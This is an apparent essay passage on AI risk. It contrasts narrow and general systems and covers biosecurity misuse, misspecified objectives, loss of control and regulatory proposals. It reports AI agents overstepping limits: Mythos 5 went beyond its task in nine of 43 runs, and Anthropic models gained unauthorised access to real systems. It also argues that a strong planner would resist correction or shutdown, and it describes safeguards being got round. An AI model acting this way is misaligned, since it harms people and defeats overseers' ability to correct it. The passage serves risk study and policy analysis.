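| Current general agent | Very strong where a computer can check the answer, weaker at judgement | Almost anything that text, code and its accounts can reach |
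| World planner (hypothetical) | Beats people at nearly everything, as reliably as Stockfish beats them at chess | Money, machines, institutions and people |

The world planner may be impossible, because the world is much less predictable than chess. This section includes it because many warnings about AI takeover concern something like it.

### Misuse needs no breadth

When someone misuses a system, they supply the goal and decide what to do with the result, so the system only has to be good at one thing that can hurt people. Skill in biology or chemistry can be used to hurt people, whereas the worst that people do with chess engines is cheat.

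*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a drug-discovery model meant to avoid toxic molecules. After researchers changed its objective, it proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. The model still only proposed molecules, but this narrow domain did not prevent it from proposing toxic ones.

Turning a list of candidates into a weapon would take much more work. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. Lack of practical skill is also still a barrier. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, however, novices with a language model were about four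 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Current models are stronger than those of mid-2025, and according to one analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, studies like the randomised one overstate the practical barrier.

General models also make narrow tools easier to use. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well language models operate protein design tools, suggests that leading models lower the barriers to protein design. They can find the relevant information, pick a suitable tool and run it. The risk from a narrow tool can therefore grow even if the tool stays the same.

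Safeguards exist at several stages, and most have known gaps:

- Training data: the developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later gave it a modest ability in the excluded area through further training.
- Access: *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026), which presents a new search method, promises to withhold trained weights for any sequences that biosecurity screening flags. But many tools are already public. One analysis found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Among those it assessed in detail and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source.
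- DNA orders: a design becomes physical only when somebody makes the DNA, so suppliers screen orders, often by comparing them with known hazardous sequences. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers showed that open-source design tools could produce variants that existing screening missed. They then worked with four suppliers to improve detection.
- Design software: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation, recommends that design tools screen both requests and results, and attach a cryptographic signature that helps investigators trace a design.
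- General models: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the company has very strong biological safeguards and has blocked possible attempts at misuse. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters, which it had not noticed at the time.

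The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons by any method, but it has no inspectors. Newer AI laws mostly concern general models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of very large models, and the EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models. A small specialised tool from a university laboratory would normally fall outside both sets of rules. Chan and colleagues write that developers and policymakers have still not drawn clear, consistently applied boundaries around the most dangerous capabilities.

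A general agent can also be misused for fraud and hacking, and it can do more of the work itself. Even a perfectly obedient world planner would be dangerous, because whoever gave it orders could overpower everyone else. Aguirre (2025) similarly argues in *Keep the Future Human* that many risks, including extreme concentration of power, would remain if AI reliably did what its users wanted.

### How a wrong objective does damage

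Suppose a hospital scores a scheduling program on average waiting time, and three operations will take six hours, two hours and one hour. In that order, the patients wait 0, 6 and 8 hours, an average of 4.7. A strong planner finds the best order, which is shortest first, and the waits fall to 0, 1 and 3 hours, an average of 1.3. But if short operations keep arriving, the patient who needs six hours may never reach the front. A weak planner that shuffled the list would eventually have treated that patient.

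This harm comes from strength alone and occurs even though the program controls only the timetable. If the hospital also lets the program control referrals, it can lower the average further by sending difficult patients elsewhere. A program limited to the timetable could not do that, however strong it was. Greater strength lets a planner exploit a mistake in its objective more thoroughly, but only through the decisions within its scope.

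A chess engine's objective is correct because the rules define a win. Its evaluator can be wrong, but the damage is a lost or drawn game. A protein designer might score how tightly a protein attaches to its target but not whether it provokes the immune system. That mistake could hurt a patient, but laboratory and clinical tests come first, so it will usually waste only time and money.

An agent that acts directly has no such delay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of a general release. The goal was narrow, but the model had a wide range of actions available.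 In nine of the 43 runs, it went beyond the intended task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

The main difficulty with the world planner is correcting it. People normally discover what they forgot to specify by watching a system get it wrong, as AlphaEvolve's users did. But a planner that expected a correction to lower its score would have a reason to prevent it, and by assumption it would usually succeed, in which case the original mistake would lead to a loss of control.

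### Loss of control needs both

To resist being switched off, a planner has to represent the switch, have an action that affects it, and have an objective that using the action would serve. Stockfish and protein design tools don't meet the first two conditions, however strong they become. Once a system meets all three, its strength affects whether people can stop it.

Current agents can meet the first two. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. A wider scan, which began with about 481 million transcripts,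 found no other case of similar or worse severity.

People could still have stopped the models in these tests, so nobody lost control in the full sense. But a boundary failed and, in at least one case, nobody noticed for months. The cause is also disputed. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz discusses, Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then retracted this. A configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but not everything they did there. A model with better judgement might have stopped when it saw signs that the systems were real.

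If boundaries can fail like this, something else must explain why there has been no catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

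This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Even so, the judgement implies that a current agent, which can act on a great deal, is safe because it is not yet strong enough, in the relevant ways, to cause a catastrophe, whereas a chess engine is strong but safe because it has almost nothing to act on.

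Safety of this second kind must be rechecked as models improve. METR's time horizons on software tasks are growing roughly tenfold a year. They don't measure the ability to escape control, and models have improved less at judgement, but the trend makes it risky to assume that last summer's limits still hold. According to the security blogger, Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" in August.

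METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out two weeks after the first review and drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Such research can increase the strength of later models whose scope is already wide.

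The world planner would have both scope and strength, so whether people kept control would depend only on its objective. People could not rely on its being too weak to take control or, once it could act, on its being confined.

### Proposals to allow narrow systems and restrict general ones

If the worst outcomes require both strength and scope, governments could try to ban only the combination. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a detailed version of this. He classifies systems by autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle) and intelligence (how well they do them). Intelligence here is close to planning strength. Generality and autonomy are separate parts of scope, since a system may understand many situations without being able to act in them.

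Aguirre would make developers of systems that are high in all three strictly liable for harm, which means that a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers would get a "safe harbor", with ordinary liability, if their system clearly lacked one of the three:

- A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow.
- A personal assistant might be general and autonomous but not very capable.
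- A powerful question-answering system might be general and capable but passive.

One argument for narrow systems is that it is easier to predict what kinds of things they will do. People can't predict a top chess program's moves, but they know it will only play chess. With a general model, even the kinds of things it will do are hard to predict.

As a backstop, Aguirre proposes hard limits on computation. Developers could use at most 10^27 operations to produce a model, which was 10 to 100 times what the leading models had used when he wrote. A running system could perform at most 10^20 operations a second. He estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second to process text at human speed, so the limit would allow at least 10,000 times that rate.

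The much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the same institute organised, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Its accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and contrasts it with AI tools that could bring health and prosperity. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

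Bengio and his colleagues also made a technical proposal in 2025, for a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own in the world. People could use it for research, or to estimate the probability that an action proposed by an AI agent would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

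These proposals draw the line in different places. A Scientist AI could understand as much of the world as the world planner does, so its safety depends entirely on the limit on its actions. Aguirre's test would allow it because it is passive. The statement's wording might ban it, because answering questions well is also a cognitive task. All three proposals would prohibit or avoid the world planner and leave chess engines and most protein design tools alone, so preventing misuse of those protein design tools requires separate rules.

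### Objections

Enforcement is hardest if it requires global agreement. Aguirre thinks at least the United States and China would have to decide against superintelligence, and others would then join an agreement with strong verification. He argues that verification is feasible because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and chips can contain hardware that reports or limits their use.

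But Aguirre admits that a limit on computation would become less useful as methods improve. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that also held for the most capable systems, a model that needed 10^27 operations today would need only about 10^25 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more and more ordinary computers. He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance. Liability avoids some of these problems, but it works only on developers whom a court can reach, and a payment after a catastrophe would be of little use.

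Restrictions would also have drawbacks. General models have produced results that narrow systems had not, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a ban could delay both cures and theorems. Aguirre argues that people can get most of the benefits from what he calls Tool AI, which may combine narrow systems with general models up to about human level, as long as people stay reliably in control.

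The record so far partly supports Aguirre. AlphaFold transformed its field without being general, and a mathematician guided Claude throughout the work on the Riemann proof, so a rule that restricted only high autonomy might have allowed that work. However, Claude's general ability in mathematics was essential, and it was well above the human-level limit in Aguirre's definition of Tool AI. Human guidance also takes time, so companies that accepted these restrictions could lose business to companies that didn't.

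The boundary of "narrow" is also unclear. Aguirre's table of definitions lists MuZero as general-purpose AI and voice assistants such as Siri as narrow. MuZero's learning method works in many games, but each trained network plays only one, while a voice assistant handles many kinds of request. Lawmakers would have to specify whether a law classifies the method, the trained network or the finished product.

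The statement's threshold, outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, could also exclude dangerous systems. An AI system could be superhuman at hacking, persuasion and AI research but still play chess at club level, as general models do now. It would fall below the threshold, yet it might be able to do most of what people fear from superintelligence. A lower threshold would cover it, but would also ban more systems that are useful but not dangerous.

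Non-agentic systems are easy to turn into agents. Someone could ask a Scientist AI which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same without a person, and the combined system would plan and act even though the Scientist AI only answers questions. Permitted narrow tools raise the same problem once a coordinator connects them. Regulators would therefore have to examine the combined system and what it can act on, including systems that users assemble after the developer releases the parts.
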